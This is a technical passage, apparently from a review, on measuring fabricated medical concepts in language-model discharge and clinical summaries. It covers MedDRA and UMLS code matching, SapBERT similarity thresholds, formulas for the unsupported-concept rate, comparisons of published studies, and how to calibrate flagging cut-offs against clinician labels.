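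Matching by code treats these names as the same concept if the terminology lists them. In MedDRA, the program also has to compare codes at the right level. "Hand pain" and "pain in hand" can be separate Lowest Level Terms, so comparing those codes is hardly better than comparing strings. Mollá and colleagues point out that one piece of text can also have several MedDRA codes, typically because it appears both as a Preferred Term and as a Lowest Level Term. If the program picks one code for the record and another for the summary, two identical phrases won't match. Converting every code to its Preferred Term before the comparison avoids both problems.

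Accepting parent and child codes would remove the false alarm for diabetes in the worked example, but it would also let some unsupported details through. If the record mentions only diabetes, a summary that mentions type 2 diabetes has added something. Shortening "type 2 diabetes" to "diabetes" loses a detail but is still correct. A careful rule would therefore accept summary concepts that are broader than those in the record and reject narrower ones. It would also limit the number of steps, because a few steps up the hierarchy can lead to headings as broad as "disease".

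Some programs instead replace the concepts in both texts with broader parent concepts before comparing them, so different concepts match if they share a parent. This can be dangerous. For example, ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) and haemorrhagic stroke (caused by bleeding) would both become "stroke", but drugs that dissolve clots can treat the first and make the second worse.

Hierarchies can also keep closely related terms apart. Vandenhende, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map*, cite "hypoglycaemia" and "blood glucose decreased". MedDRA classifies the first as a metabolic disorder and the second as a test result, so they have different Preferred Terms in different branches, and a parent-or-child rule won't match them.

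### Matching by similarity

Similarity rules score how alike two concepts are and count them as a match if the score reaches a threshold, rather than requiring identical codes. The simplest scores compare spelling. Edit distance counts the letters that a program must add, remove or change to turn one word into another. "Furosemde" is one edit away from "furosemide", so edit distance is good for catching typing errors. But "hypertension" is only two edits away from "hypotension", which means the opposite. Spelling is therefore a poor guide to meaning, and a program that uses it needs a high similarity threshold.

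Embedding similarity tries to compare the meanings directly. A neural network turns each mention into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the program measures the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

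The score is only useful if the network places synonyms close together. SapBERT, a popular choice for medical terms, was trained to do this on synonyms from UMLS, as Chang and Sung describe. A program that uses SapBERT can compare mentions without assigning codes and can handle names that no dictionary lists.

### Choosing the matching threshold

In *SPEER*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024) used SapBERT in a system that summarises hospital stays. Stanza's clinical model first found the problems, tests and treatments in the notes. To decide which mentions were synonyms, the researchers labelled 1,000 pairs by hand as synonymous or unrelated. They chose a threshold of 0.75 because it gave the highest F1 against these labels. They used the same matching method to estimate how often the summaries contained unsupported concepts.

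Setting the threshold from labelled pairs is much better than guessing, but F1 may not be the right measure for a fabrication check. It combines precision *P* and recall *R* as follows:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 weights precision and recall equally. A threshold with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7 has an F1 of 0.79, and so does one with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.9. In a fabrication check, the first threshold misses three in ten pairs of true synonyms, which leads to false alarms. At the second, three in ten of the matches the program accepts are wrong, and any of these could hide a fabrication. A hospital that worries more about missed fabrications should choose a higher threshold than the one that maximises F1.

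The labels also had no category for pairs that are related but not synonymous, such as a disease and the test that detects it, so the person labelling had to put these in one of the two categories. A fabrication check should treat them as unrelated, because a record that mentions the test doesn't support a summary that mentions the disease.

Vandenhende and colleagues show how quickly precision and recall change with the threshold. Their program takes a medical topic, such as insomnia, and looks for all the MedDRA Preferred Terms that belong to it. They compared its answers with the US Food and Drug Administration's lists for 104 topics.

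| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

F1 again peaks at a threshold of 0.75, but this is probably a coincidence, because the program uses a different neural network and scores from different networks aren't directly comparable. Even the best F1 is low, partly because the task is harder than finding synonyms. A topic like insomnia also includes related terms such as "early morning awakening".

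The best threshold also varied by topic, from 0.55 for cancer to 0.85 for palpitations, so a single threshold for all medical concepts may be too loose for some and too strict for others.

Vandenhende and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the program, recommend starting with a threshold of about 0.60. This is reasonable for their purpose, because an expert reviews the terms the program accepts and can delete the wrong ones. The same threshold would be a bad choice for a fabrication check, because the reviewer sees only the concepts that failed to match and so can't correct wrong matches.

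### How chains join different concepts

After choosing the threshold, Adams and colleagues grouped the mentions in each patient's notes. They linked two mentions if their text was identical or their similarity was at least 0.75, and treated each set of linked mentions as one medical concept. This reduced about 1,666 mentions per hospital stay to 473 concepts, which made it easier to choose what the summary should include.

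Links can form chains that put terms with different meanings in the same group. One group from Adams and colleagues contains "leukocytosis", "WBC count", "WBC" and "white blood cell". Leukocytosis is an abnormally high number of white blood cells, so the program links it directly to "WBC count". That link then puts it in the same group as "WBC" and "white blood cell". Adams and colleagues acknowledge that members of a group may share a topic without being exactly the same concept.

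A chain can connect two concepts that have little similarity to each other. A cosine similarity of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41.4 degrees. If A and B are that far apart, and so are B and C, then A and C can be up to 83 degrees apart, a similarity of only 0.125. With three links, the similarity between the two ends can be negative. These are worst cases, and most real chains will be tighter, but a long hospital record gives the program many opportunities to build a loose one.

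Suppose a record gives a normal white blood cell count, but the summary wrongly reports leukocytosis, which might lead a doctor to look for an infection. If the program matches any two concepts in the same group, it will treat the leukocytosis as supported. Almost every hospital patient has a blood count, so the program would rarely flag this error.

A program can avoid chains by requiring a direct link between the mention in the summary and one in the record, or by forming a group only if every member is similar enough to every other member. Neither change fully solves the problem in this example, because the direct similarity between "leukocytosis" and "WBC count" is above the threshold. The program could also refuse to match a problem with a test. Stanza's labels would make this rule easy to add, but the rule would also separate pairs like "anaemia" and "low haemoglobin" if Stanza labelled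 one as a problem and the other as a test.

### Matching patients' own words

All these rules work best when both texts use clinical language. Some source records, such as transcripts of consultations in which the patient does much of the talking, contain a lot of everyday language. The 2025 shared task of the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA), a competition for research teams, shows how difficult it is to map such language to MedDRA.

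Mollá and colleagues, who organised the task, took posts from a forum where patients review their medicines. Each team received the posts with the side effects already marked and had to match each side effect to one of 74,359 MedDRA terms. In one post, the correct term for "not able to remember things" was "memory impairment". Eight teams took part in the final test. The table compares the two winners with the organisers' baselines.

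| System | Correct first choice | Correct term in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| MonoLink (joint winner) | 39.8% | 85.5% |
| NoviceTrio (joint winner) | 34.9% | 72.3% |
| SapBERT, without further training | 32.5% | 73.5% |
| String similarity | 12.1% | 16.9% |

The string baseline did badly because patients' words often have little in common with the official terms. SapBERT did much better, and only the winning team beat it. That team's lead was too small to rule out chance, because the final test had only about 85 marked side effects.

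Several teams had scored far higher on earlier practice data than on the final test, with one team falling from 79.8% to 18.1%. Only about 16% of the correct answers in the practice data were terms that the teams hadn't seen in training, compared with 72% in the final test. The organisers suspect that the systems had become too dependent on familiar terms. The organisers had also deliberately chosen final test phrases that differed from earlier examples and from MedDRA's own wording, so the results are probably worse than they would be on a typical set of posts.

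Douglas, who built MonoLink, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose among the candidate terms. Newer models may do better, but part of the difficulty comes from MedDRA. In one of Douglas's examples, six of the system's top ten candidates were different MedDRA terms for urinary retention, all with the same CUI in UMLS. The competition counts choosing the wrong one as an error, but a concept check that compares CUIs would match any of the six to "urinary retention" in the summary. The competition scores therefore understate how well these systems would work for such a check.

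## Calculating the share of unsupported concepts

After matching the concepts in a summary against those in the patient's record, the program usually scores the summary by the share of its concepts that have no match. Researchers calculate this share in several ways, and some scores with similar names don't use the record at all.

### The basic formula

Let *S* be the set of concepts in the summary and *N* the set of concepts in the patient's notes. Mehenni and Zouaq define what they call a hallucination score, here the unsupported-concept rate, as:

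unsupported-concept rate = |*S* − *N*| / |*S*|

*S* − *N* is the set of concepts that are in the summary but not in the notes, and the vertical bars mean the number of concepts in a set. The rate is 0 if every concept in the summary has a match in the notes and 1 if none does. A set contains each concept only once, so five mentions of furosemide count as one concept. If the extractor finds no concepts in the summary, the formula divides by zero. A program should report this as a failure, because recording it as 0 would make the summary look fully supported.

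The invented summary of the 72-year-old woman has seven concepts. If the program requires identical codes, three of them (diabetes mellitus, heart failure and warfarin) have no match in the record, so the share of unsupported concepts is 3/7, or 43%. If the program also accepts summary concepts broader than those in the record, "diabetes mellitus" matches "type 2 diabetes mellitus" and the share falls to 2/7, or 29%.

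Only the warfarin counts as a fabrication. The other three false facts (the chest pain, the stroke and the doubled dose of furosemide) don't raise the rate, because the record mentions all three concepts.

The program can also score each sentence separately.

| Concepts in the sentence | Rate with identical codes | Rate with broader terms accepted | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, hypertension, heart failure | 2/3 (67%) | 1/3 (33%) | 0 |
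| Chest pain, stroke | 0/2 (0%) | 0/2 (0%) | 2 |
| Furosemide, warfarin | 1/2 (50%) | 1/2 (50%) | 2 |

When only identical codes count as a match, the sentence with the highest rate of unsupported concepts contains no false facts. But the sentence about chest pain and stroke is entirely false and has a rate of 0 under both rules.

Correcting a summary can raise its rate of unsupported concepts. Suppose an editor deletes the chest pain, stroke and warfarin and corrects the dose of furosemide. The summary now has no false facts, but two of its four remaining concepts, diabetes and heart failure, still have no identical code in the record. The rate rises from 43% to 50% because the deleted chest pain and stroke, though false, had counted as supported. If the program accepts broader terms, the rate falls, but only from 29% to 25%.

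A model can also lower its rate by adding more supported concepts. If the original summary had also mentioned the woman's shortness of breath, leg swelling, echocardiogram and ejection fraction, the rate with identical codes would have been 3/11, or 27%, even though the invented warfarin was still in the text. A reviewer therefore needs a list of the unmatched concepts as well as the rate.

### Counting mentions

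Adams and colleagues, whose *SPEER* system summarises hospital stays, count mentions instead of unique concepts:

hallucination rate = (summary mentions with no synonym in the notes) / (all summary mentions)

They chose this version so that a model would get a worse score for repeating an unsupported concept. The invented summary mentions each of its concepts once, so both methods give 3/7 if they accept the same matches. If the model mentioned warfarin twice more, the concept rate would still be 3/7, but the mention rate would rise to 5/9, or 56%. If it mentioned furosemide twice more instead, the mention rate would fall to 3/9, or 33%.

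Counting unique concepts is probably better for deciding what a person should review, since the reviewer only has to look up warfarin once. Counting every mention makes more sense for comparing models, because a summary that mentions an invented drug repeatedly is worse than one that mentions it once.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the rates of many summaries. Suppose one summary has 1 unsupported concept out of 2 and another has 1 out of 50. The average of the two rates is 26%, but the rate for all the concepts together is 2 out of 52, or about 4%. Averaging the rates gives every summary equal weight, so very short summaries can have a large effect on the result.

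### Accepting concepts from a clinician's summary

Mehenni and Zouaq also report an adjusted score, which accepts a concept if it occurs in either the notes or the reference summary. With *R* as the set of concepts in the reference summary, the formula is:

adjusted rate = |*S* − (*N* ∪ *R*)| / |*S*|

The symbol ∪ combines the two sets. The adjusted rate cannot exceed the basic rate, because including the reference can add matches but not remove them. Mehenni and Zouaq wanted the adjustment to allow for concepts that a reader could infer from the notes. It can also compensate for some extraction errors. If the extractor misses "HTN" in the record but finds "hypertension" in the reference, the program no longer counts hypertension as unsupported.

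Suppose the woman's own doctor wrote this reference summary:

> 72-year-old woman with diabetes and hypertension, admitted with new heart failure. Improved on furosemide.

Diabetes and heart failure now have matches, so the only unsupported concept is warfarin, which is a real fabrication. The adjusted rate is 1/7, or 14%.

Shing and colleagues proposed the same calculation three years earlier under the name "incorrect hallucination rate", but with a different extractor. The table shows how the two formulas treat a concept in a generated summary.

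| Where else the concept occurs | Basic rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Record and reference summary | Supported | Supported |
| Record only | Supported | Supported |
| Reference summary only | Unsupported | Accepted |
| Neither | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The basic and adjusted rates differ only when the reference contains a concept that the record does not. If a model wrote "angina" in Shing and colleagues' angina case, the basic rate would count it as unsupported but the adjusted rate would not. The adjusted rate therefore partly measures whether a summary is factual as well as whether it is faithful.

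The adjusted rate is also of little use in everyday care because it requires a clinician's summary of the same stay, and a hospital that already has one has less need for a generated summary. Researchers can use the adjusted rate to compare models on old records, but a live check has to rely on the basic rate.

### Adding a measure of coverage

A low unsupported-concept rate doesn't mean that a summary is useful, since a summary that contains only "hypertension" would score 0. Shing and colleagues therefore also measure how many of the important concepts a summary includes. They treat a concept as important if it occurs in both the record and the reference:

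faithfulness-adjusted precision = |*S* ∩ *N* ∩ *R*| / |*S*|

faithfulness-adjusted recall = |*S* ∩ *N* ∩ *R*| / |*N* ∩ *R*|

The symbol ∩ keeps only the concepts that the sets have in common. Recall doesn't penalise a model for leaving out the angina, because the model couldn't have found it in the notes. Shing and colleagues combine precision *P* and recall *R*<sub>c</sub> in a score that treats recall as three times as important:

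F3 = 10*PR*<sub>c</sub> / (9*P* + *R*<sub>c</sub>)

They favour recall because a clinician can ignore irrelevant details but may not notice that something is missing.

In the invented case, the record and the reference share two codes, hypertension and furosemide, and the summary contains both. Precision is 2/7 and recall is 2/2, which gives an F3 of 0.80. This is a high score for a summary with four false facts, so F3 is a poor guide to safety.

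One of Shing and colleagues' results shows the opposite problem. A simple baseline copied the relevant section from earlier notes, but for the shortest sections it usually copied only the title. Judged by precision alone, it would have looked excellent on the "chief complaint" section, where its precision was 97.4% but its recall was 49.7%.

### Scores that ignore the record

Many studies report a concept score that compares the generated text only with a reference. One of these is MEDCON, which *ACI-BENCH* (2023) uses to evaluate notes that models write from conversations between doctors and patients. QuickUMLS extracts the UMLS concepts from the generated note and the clinician's note, and MEDCON is the F1 of the two sets:

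F1 = 2|*S* ∩ *R*| / (|*S*| + |*R*|)

MEDCON uses the usual F1 formula. Precision is the share of the generated note's concepts that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's concepts that are in the generated note. MEDCON keeps only certain groups of concepts, including disorders, drugs, devices and anatomy but not procedures, so an invented operation might not affect the score.

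UMLS-F1 is the same kind of measure. *JMLR* (2024) uses it to compare a model's output with a correct text, extracting the concepts with SciSpacy. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) reports only the recall component, |*S* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|, which is the share of concepts in a biomedical article's original abstract that also appear in the generated one.

These scores measure agreement with another writer's choice of content, which is different from support in the record. Compare the false summary of the 72-year-old woman with this faithful one:

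> 72-year-old woman with diabetes and hypertension, admitted with shortness of breath and leg swelling. Ejection fraction 35%. Started furosemide.

| | False summary | Faithful summary |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 7 | 6 |
| Concepts also in the four-concept reference | 4 | 3 |
| F1 against the reference | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Unsupported-concept rate, broader terms accepted | 29% | 0% |

The false summary has the better F1 because it names heart failure, as the doctor did. The faithful summary describes the symptoms and the scan result instead, and including three concepts that the doctor left out lowers its F1. The unsupported-concept rate ranks the summaries correctly here, even though it misses three of the false facts.

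The results of *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) show a similar conflict. In this study, 18 language models explained discharge instructions to simulated patients and then wrote each patient a personal summary. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest UMLS-F1, 0.43, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5 mini. But another language model, acting as judge, rated GPT-5 mini highest for factual accuracy, at 4.97 compared with 4.62 for Llama. The judge may have made mistakes, but a good summary could also be expected to differ from the reference, because the models had to adapt their explanations to each patient.

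A score's name doesn't reliably indicate which texts it compares. "UMLS Recall" in *Divide-Prompt-Refine* requires a reference abstract, but *Query-Guided Self-Supervised Summarization of Nursing Notes* (2024) reports measures called UMLS-Recall and UMLS-FDR for summaries that had no reference. FDR usually stands for "false discovery rate", which in this setting would be the share of a summary's concepts that the original note does not support. Comparing two scores therefore requires checking whether each uses the record, a reference or both.

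### Results from 2021 to 2024

The early results come from older models, so they are weak evidence of how often current models invent facts. They are more useful for showing how the score behaves.

Shing and colleagues used about 6,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Their models wrote seven sections of the discharge summary. The incorrect hallucination rate was fairly low for every section except family history, where two models often wrote "no family history". Clinicians had mostly written some version of "non-contributory", and the earlier notes had often left the section blank. Much of the high rate therefore came from this stock phrase, but some summaries followed the phrase with a specific condition, such as arrhythmia, that the notes did not mention.

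Mehenni and Zouaq tested two small language models, Phi-3 and Zephyr, on 400 randomly chosen MIMIC-III admissions. The models wrote the "Brief Hospital Course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The baseline used a single prompt. Their method instead prompts the model about one SNOMED CT concept at a time and favours answers that resemble the note and contain related concepts. It then removes less relevant concepts and has the model combine the remaining answers into a summary.

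| Model | Method | Basic rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | Single prompt | 45.70% | 38.68% |
| | One concept at a time | 38.47% | 33.54% |
| | Same, with less relevant concepts removed | 37.95% | 33.08% |
| Zephyr | Single prompt | 45.43% | 41.60% |
| | One concept at a time | 45.00% | 41.18% |
| | Same, with less relevant concepts removed | 43.76% | 40.39% |

The full method lowered the basic rate by 7.75 percentage points for Phi-3 but by only 1.67 for Zephyr. Accepting concepts from the reference had a modest effect, removing about 15% of Phi-3's unsupported concepts and 8% of Zephyr's with a single prompt.

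The rates include supported concepts that MedCAT, the extractor, missed in the notes or coded differently, so they do not show that the models invented over a third of their medical content. No clinician checked the summaries, and Mehenni and Zouaq warn that their automatic scores may not always be reliable. They also used MedCAT both to guide the models' writing and to score the results, so some of the improvement may come from wording that MedCAT codes more consistently rather than from fewer fabrications.

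Adams and colleagues trained Zephyr and another small model, Mistral, on about 167,000 stays at a New York hospital. They compared three ways of using the models. In the unguided version, the model summarised the notes. In the second, it also received a list of important medical terms from the notes. In the third, SPEER, the program marked the important terms where they occurred in the notes, and before writing each sentence, the model listed the terms to use in it. The table shows Mistral's hallucination rates on three sets of records.

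| Test records | Unguided | List in the prompt | SPEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2020–2023 | 16.1% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| New York, 2010–2014 | 9.9% | 9.1% | 7.5% |
| MIMIC-III | 11.6% | 17.1% | 4.0% |
| Average | 12.6% | 15.1% | 7.8% |

On average, giving Mistral a list of terms from the notes made its summaries less faithful. Adams and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the list and made less use of the terms' context in the notes. SPEER had the lowest rate on all three sets.

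Part of SPEER's advantage follows from its design, because it trains the model to reuse terms from the notes and the score measures whether a summary's terms occur in the notes. A summary could contain only terms from the notes and still make false statements about the patient. As a partial check, Adams and colleagues also used ClinDistill, a model that predicts how faithful each sentence is. Mistral's average ClinDistill score improved from 0.886 without guidance to 0.947 with SPEER. But on the 2010–2014 records it fell from 1.02 to 0.872, even though the hallucination rate improved.

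### Why the results for Zephyr aren't comparable

Unguided Zephyr had a hallucination rate of 12.1% on MIMIC-III in Adams and colleagues' study and 45.43% in Mehenni and Zouaq's. Both studies used the same base model and had it write the same section of the discharge summary. Training on hospital records may explain part of the gap, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

| | Adams and colleagues | Mehenni and Zouaq |
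|---|---|---|
| Training | About 167,000 hospital stays | No extra training |
| Extractor | Stanza | MedCAT |
| Matching | Identical text or similar SapBERT vectors | SNOMED CT concepts |
| Unit | Mentions | Unique concepts |
| MIMIC-III test records | 900 stays, about 163 notes each | 400 stays, about 8 notes each |

Several of these differences would probably lower the rate in Adams and colleagues' study even if the summaries were identical. Their matching threshold of 0.75 accepts some merely related terms that a comparison of codes would reject, as well as true synonyms that MedCAT might code differently. The number of notes may matter even more, because a summary concept is much more likely to have a match in 163 notes than in 8.

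Other differences could move the rate in either direction. Counting mentions lowers the rate if a summary mostly repeats supported concepts and raises it if the summary mostly repeats unsupported ones. Training on clinicians' summaries does not reliably reduce hallucinations, and in Seethakantha and colleagues' study it nearly doubled them.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give trained and untrained versions of Zephyr the same records and score both with the same extractor and matching rule. Comparisons within each study are more trustworthy because these choices stayed the same, but a method can still have an unfair advantage if it uses the tools that calculate the score.

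### Using the check to improve a model

Seethakantha and colleagues had the small Llama model revise the drafts that MedCAT flagged, then trained it on pairs of drafts and revisions to prefer the revisions. Clinicians counted the remaining hallucinations without knowing which system had written each summary.

| Version | Unsupported conditions, procedures and medications | Contradictions | Other | Total |
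|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11 | 8 | 10 | 29 |
| Revised without a detector | 18 | 2 | 11 | 31 |
| Revised with MedCAT | 11 | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| Trained on MedCAT-guided revisions | 4 | 8 | 3 | 15 |

MedCAT should be best at finding unsupported conditions, procedures and medications. The summaries had 11 of these both before and after revision with MedCAT, but the number rose to 18 when the model revised its drafts without a detector. MedCAT may therefore have prevented the model from adding new concepts as it rewrote the text. It probably had little to do with the fall in contradictions, which was almost as large without a detector.

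Training had a clearer effect. Unsupported conditions, procedures and medications fell from 11 to 4, while contradictions stayed at 8. This would be expected of a model that learned from a concept check, because a contradiction often uses a concept already in the record. But the counts are small, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Using the check for training creates a further problem for evaluation. If a model learns to avoid concepts that MedCAT flags, the unsupported-concept rate that MedCAT measures will probably fall, even if the model still makes errors that MedCAT misses. Seethakantha and colleagues avoided this problem by having clinicians count the errors.

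### Short summaries and long records

The shorter the summary, the more a single unsupported concept raises the rate. *What's in a Summary?* (Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2021) used MedCAT to analyse 109,726 hospital stays in New York. On average, the clinicians' summaries contained 26 unique concepts and the source notes 265. In a summary with 26 concepts, each unsupported concept adds 1/26, or about 4 percentage points, so a summary with one invented drug has a lower rate (4%) than one with three harmless false alarms (about 12%).

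The rate for a single summary also varies a lot by chance because each summary contains few concepts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of inventing each concept, independently of the others, and the check finds every invented concept without raising false alarms. About 6% of its 26-concept summaries would have a rate of 0, and about 11% would have a rate of 19% or more. The average of 400 such summaries would usually be within one percentage point of 10%. The rate is therefore much more useful for comparing models over many summaries than for judging one summary.

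An invented concept is more likely to match a longer record by accident. For example, if a model invents a concept by picking at random from 5,000 possibilities, a record with 265 of those concepts would contain it 5.3% of the time, and a record with 1,000 would contain it 20% of the time.

Real fabrications are probably more likely to match the record than this, because models tend to invent things that fit the patient. A model that summarises a heart patient's stay is more likely to invent warfarin than a drug for malaria, and a long cardiac record is also more likely to mention warfarin. A doctor might have written in one note that the team considered the drug and decided against it. The program would then find "warfarin" in the record and treat the invented prescription as supported.

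The MIMIC-III records in the SPEER study were more than three times as long as the New York records, and SPEER had its lowest hallucination rate on them. Accidental matches may have contributed, but they can't fully explain the low rate, because unguided Mistral had a lower rate on the shorter 2010–2014 records than on MIMIC-III.

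## Setting the cut-off for flagging a summary

To act on the unsupported-concept rate, a hospital needs a cut-off above which the program flags a summary. The program might then reject the summary and have the model generate another, send it to a clinician for review or, if researchers are assembling training data, leave it out. Wrongly rejecting a summary wastes a little computing time, while wrongly referring one wastes a clinician's time, so a cut-off that suits one purpose may not suit another. The cut-off is separate from the matching threshold, which determines whether two concepts count as the same.

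A program can flag whole summaries, sentences or single concepts. A single concept needs no percentage cut-off because it either has a match or doesn't, so the program can highlight the unmatched ones. Cai, Liu and colleagues built an alert of this kind for summaries that patients take home (*Generation of Patient After-Visit Summaries to Support Physicians*). Their neural network labels each word as supported or hallucinated, so the physician can see which phrase to check. With highlighting, someone still has to look at every summary. A cut-off for whole summaries lets clinicians skip those that pass, which saves more time but makes it less likely that anyone will notice an error the program missed.

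### Why the length of the summary matters

Suppose a hospital flags every summary with a rate above 10%. The faithful summary of the 72-year-old woman has six concepts. If the program requires identical codes, "diabetes" has no match, so the rate is 1/6, or 17%, and the program wrongly flags the summary. Another patient's summary has 40 concepts, one of which is an invented prescription for warfarin. Its rate is 2.5%, so the program doesn't flag it.

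A 10% cut-off allows no unsupported concepts in a summary with fewer than ten concepts, but it allows four in a summary with 40. Lowering the cut-off to 2% would catch the warfarin, but it would also flag every summary with fewer than 50 concepts that contained any unmatched concept, even a harmless one.

One solution is to base the cut-off on the number of unmatched concepts instead of their share. Another is to use different cut-offs for different kinds of concept. For example, the program could flag any summary with an unmatched drug and apply a percentage only to symptoms and conditions, where differences in wording cause more false alarms.

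### Labelling a sample

Calibration means trying several cut-offs on summaries that clinicians have already checked and measuring the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of each. Sensitivity is the percentage the program flags among summaries that contain a fabrication, and the false-alarm rate is the percentage it flags among those that don't. Specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

Clinicians first have to compare each summary in the sample with its record. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. It also helps to record the type of each error, so that a hospital can measure sensitivity for the errors that a concept check should find, separately from errors such as wrong dates. Under the labelling guide that Seethakantha and colleagues used, each error gets the most specific type that applies, so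 an invented drug counts as an unsupported medication rather than an unsupported name.

The labels should identify the unsupported concepts as well as the summaries that contain them. Suppose a summary contains an invented stroke, which the program misses, and a correct abbreviation, which it wrongly flags. If only whole summaries are labelled, the flag counts as correct even though it directs the reviewer to the wrong term.

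Labelling is slow, and experts often disagree. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts each spent 20 hours on 100 generated summaries and then 4 hours resolving their differences. They found an average of 1.14 hallucinations per summary but had agreed on only 0.67 of them. They compared the summaries with only one section of the discharge summary, and checking a full record takes much longer. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022), a clinician needed four days to review the charts of 10 patients and rate three summaries for each.

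The sample also has to be large enough to contain many fabrications. If 10% of summaries have one, a sample of 100 will contain about 10. If the program flags 8 of these, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If it flags 80 of 100 fabrications in a sample of 1,000 summaries, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. But at 12 minutes per summary, labelling that sample would take each expert 200 hours.

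Labelling all the flagged summaries but only a few of those that passed saves work, but it can give a misleading estimate of how many errors the program missed. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gives an example. For each version of the system, the developers had GPT-5 recheck 50 answers that an automatic detector had passed and applied the resulting error rate to about 2,800 answers. The language model with the lowest rate of genuine hallucinations, 0.97%, had the highest estimated rate, 96.0%. That model wrote the longest answers, and GPT-5 counted any statement missing from three retrieved passages as unsupported, even if it was medically sound. The developers concluded that the estimate reflected answer length and did not rely on it. Labelling more answers would not have helped, because the labelling rule was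 wrong.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Once the labels are ready, the program scores the sample and the hospital compares the results at different cut-offs. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for one that does no better than guessing.

The curve shows which combinations of errors are possible, but the hospital has to decide how bad each error is. The next table uses invented figures for 1,000 summaries, of which 100 contain a fabrication. The last three columns give the total harm, measured in false alarms, if one missed fabrication is as bad as 5, 20 or 50 false alarms.

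| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Missed | False alarms | Cost (1 miss = 5) | Cost (1 miss = 20) | Cost (1 miss = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 60% | 5 | 540 | 565 | 640 | **790** |
| 5% | 90% | 40% | 10 | 360 | 410 | **560** | 860 |
| 15% | 80% | 20% | 20 | 180 | **280** | 580 | 1,180 |
| 25% | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 295 | 1,045 | 2,545 |
| 40% | 25% | 1% | 75 | 9 | 384 | 1,509 | 3,759 |

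The best cut-off, in bold, falls from 15% to 0% as missed fabrications are given more weight relative to false alarms. At 0%, the program flags any summary with an unmatched concept. Clinicians have to choose the weighting, because it depends on how much harm an error could do and how likely someone is to catch it later.

The chosen cut-off will usually do somewhat worse on new summaries, because the hospital picked it for its results on one sample. The hospital should therefore test the cut-off, without changing it, on summaries of other patients. Splitting the sample at random may not keep the patients separate. The 100 generated summaries in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* came from only 20 patients' texts, so a random split would probably put summaries of the same patient in both halves.

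The hospital should repeat the test after any change to the extractor, the terminology, the type of note or the way the model writes its summaries. A new extractor may find more concepts in both texts, and a longer record makes accidental matches more likely. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts in each consultation before writing the note, their reviewers found 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 9 when the model wrote the notes directly from a structured prompt. Fabrications may have become far more common with the same consultations, which would change the proportion of flags that are correct even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

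### Why most flags may be false

At the 15% cut-off in the table, both sensitivity and specificity are 80%. The program correctly flags 80 of the 100 summaries with a fabrication, but it also flags 180 of the 900 without one. Only 80 of its 260 flags are right, a precision of 31%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *p* (the share of summaries that contain a fabrication):

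precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The check is still useful in this case. A clinician who reads the 260 flagged summaries finds 80 of the fabrications without reading the other 740. Of those 740, 2.7% contain a fabrication, compared with 10% of all the summaries. But a clinician who finds nothing wrong in two out of three flagged summaries may start to ignore the flags.

Published base rates vary widely. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 2 of 100 clinical summaries. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians judged 97 of 104 summaries accurate, which leaves 6.7% with some kind of error. Kornblith reported 42% for GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits. These studies define errors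 differently, but the table shows how much the base rate matters if sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

| Base rate | True flags per 1,000 summaries | False flags per 1,000 summaries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| 6.7% | 54 | 187 | 22% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 42% | 336 | 116 | 74% |

As models improve and invent fewer facts, a check with a fixed cut-off will therefore produce a larger share of false flags.

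The problem is worse for single sentences, because a much smaller share of them contain errors. At the 1.47% rate Asgari and colleagues found, a program with 80% sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag about 153 of the 191 sentences with hallucinations and wrongly flag about 2,562 others. Its precision would be under 6%, and clinicians would have to check six flags in an average note. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.2%.

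Even this calculation overstates how well a concept check works, because it assumes the check finds every kind of hallucination equally well. Only 82 of the 191 hallucinations were fabrications. The rest were 56 wrong negations, 33 errors of context, and 20 unsupported claims about causes.

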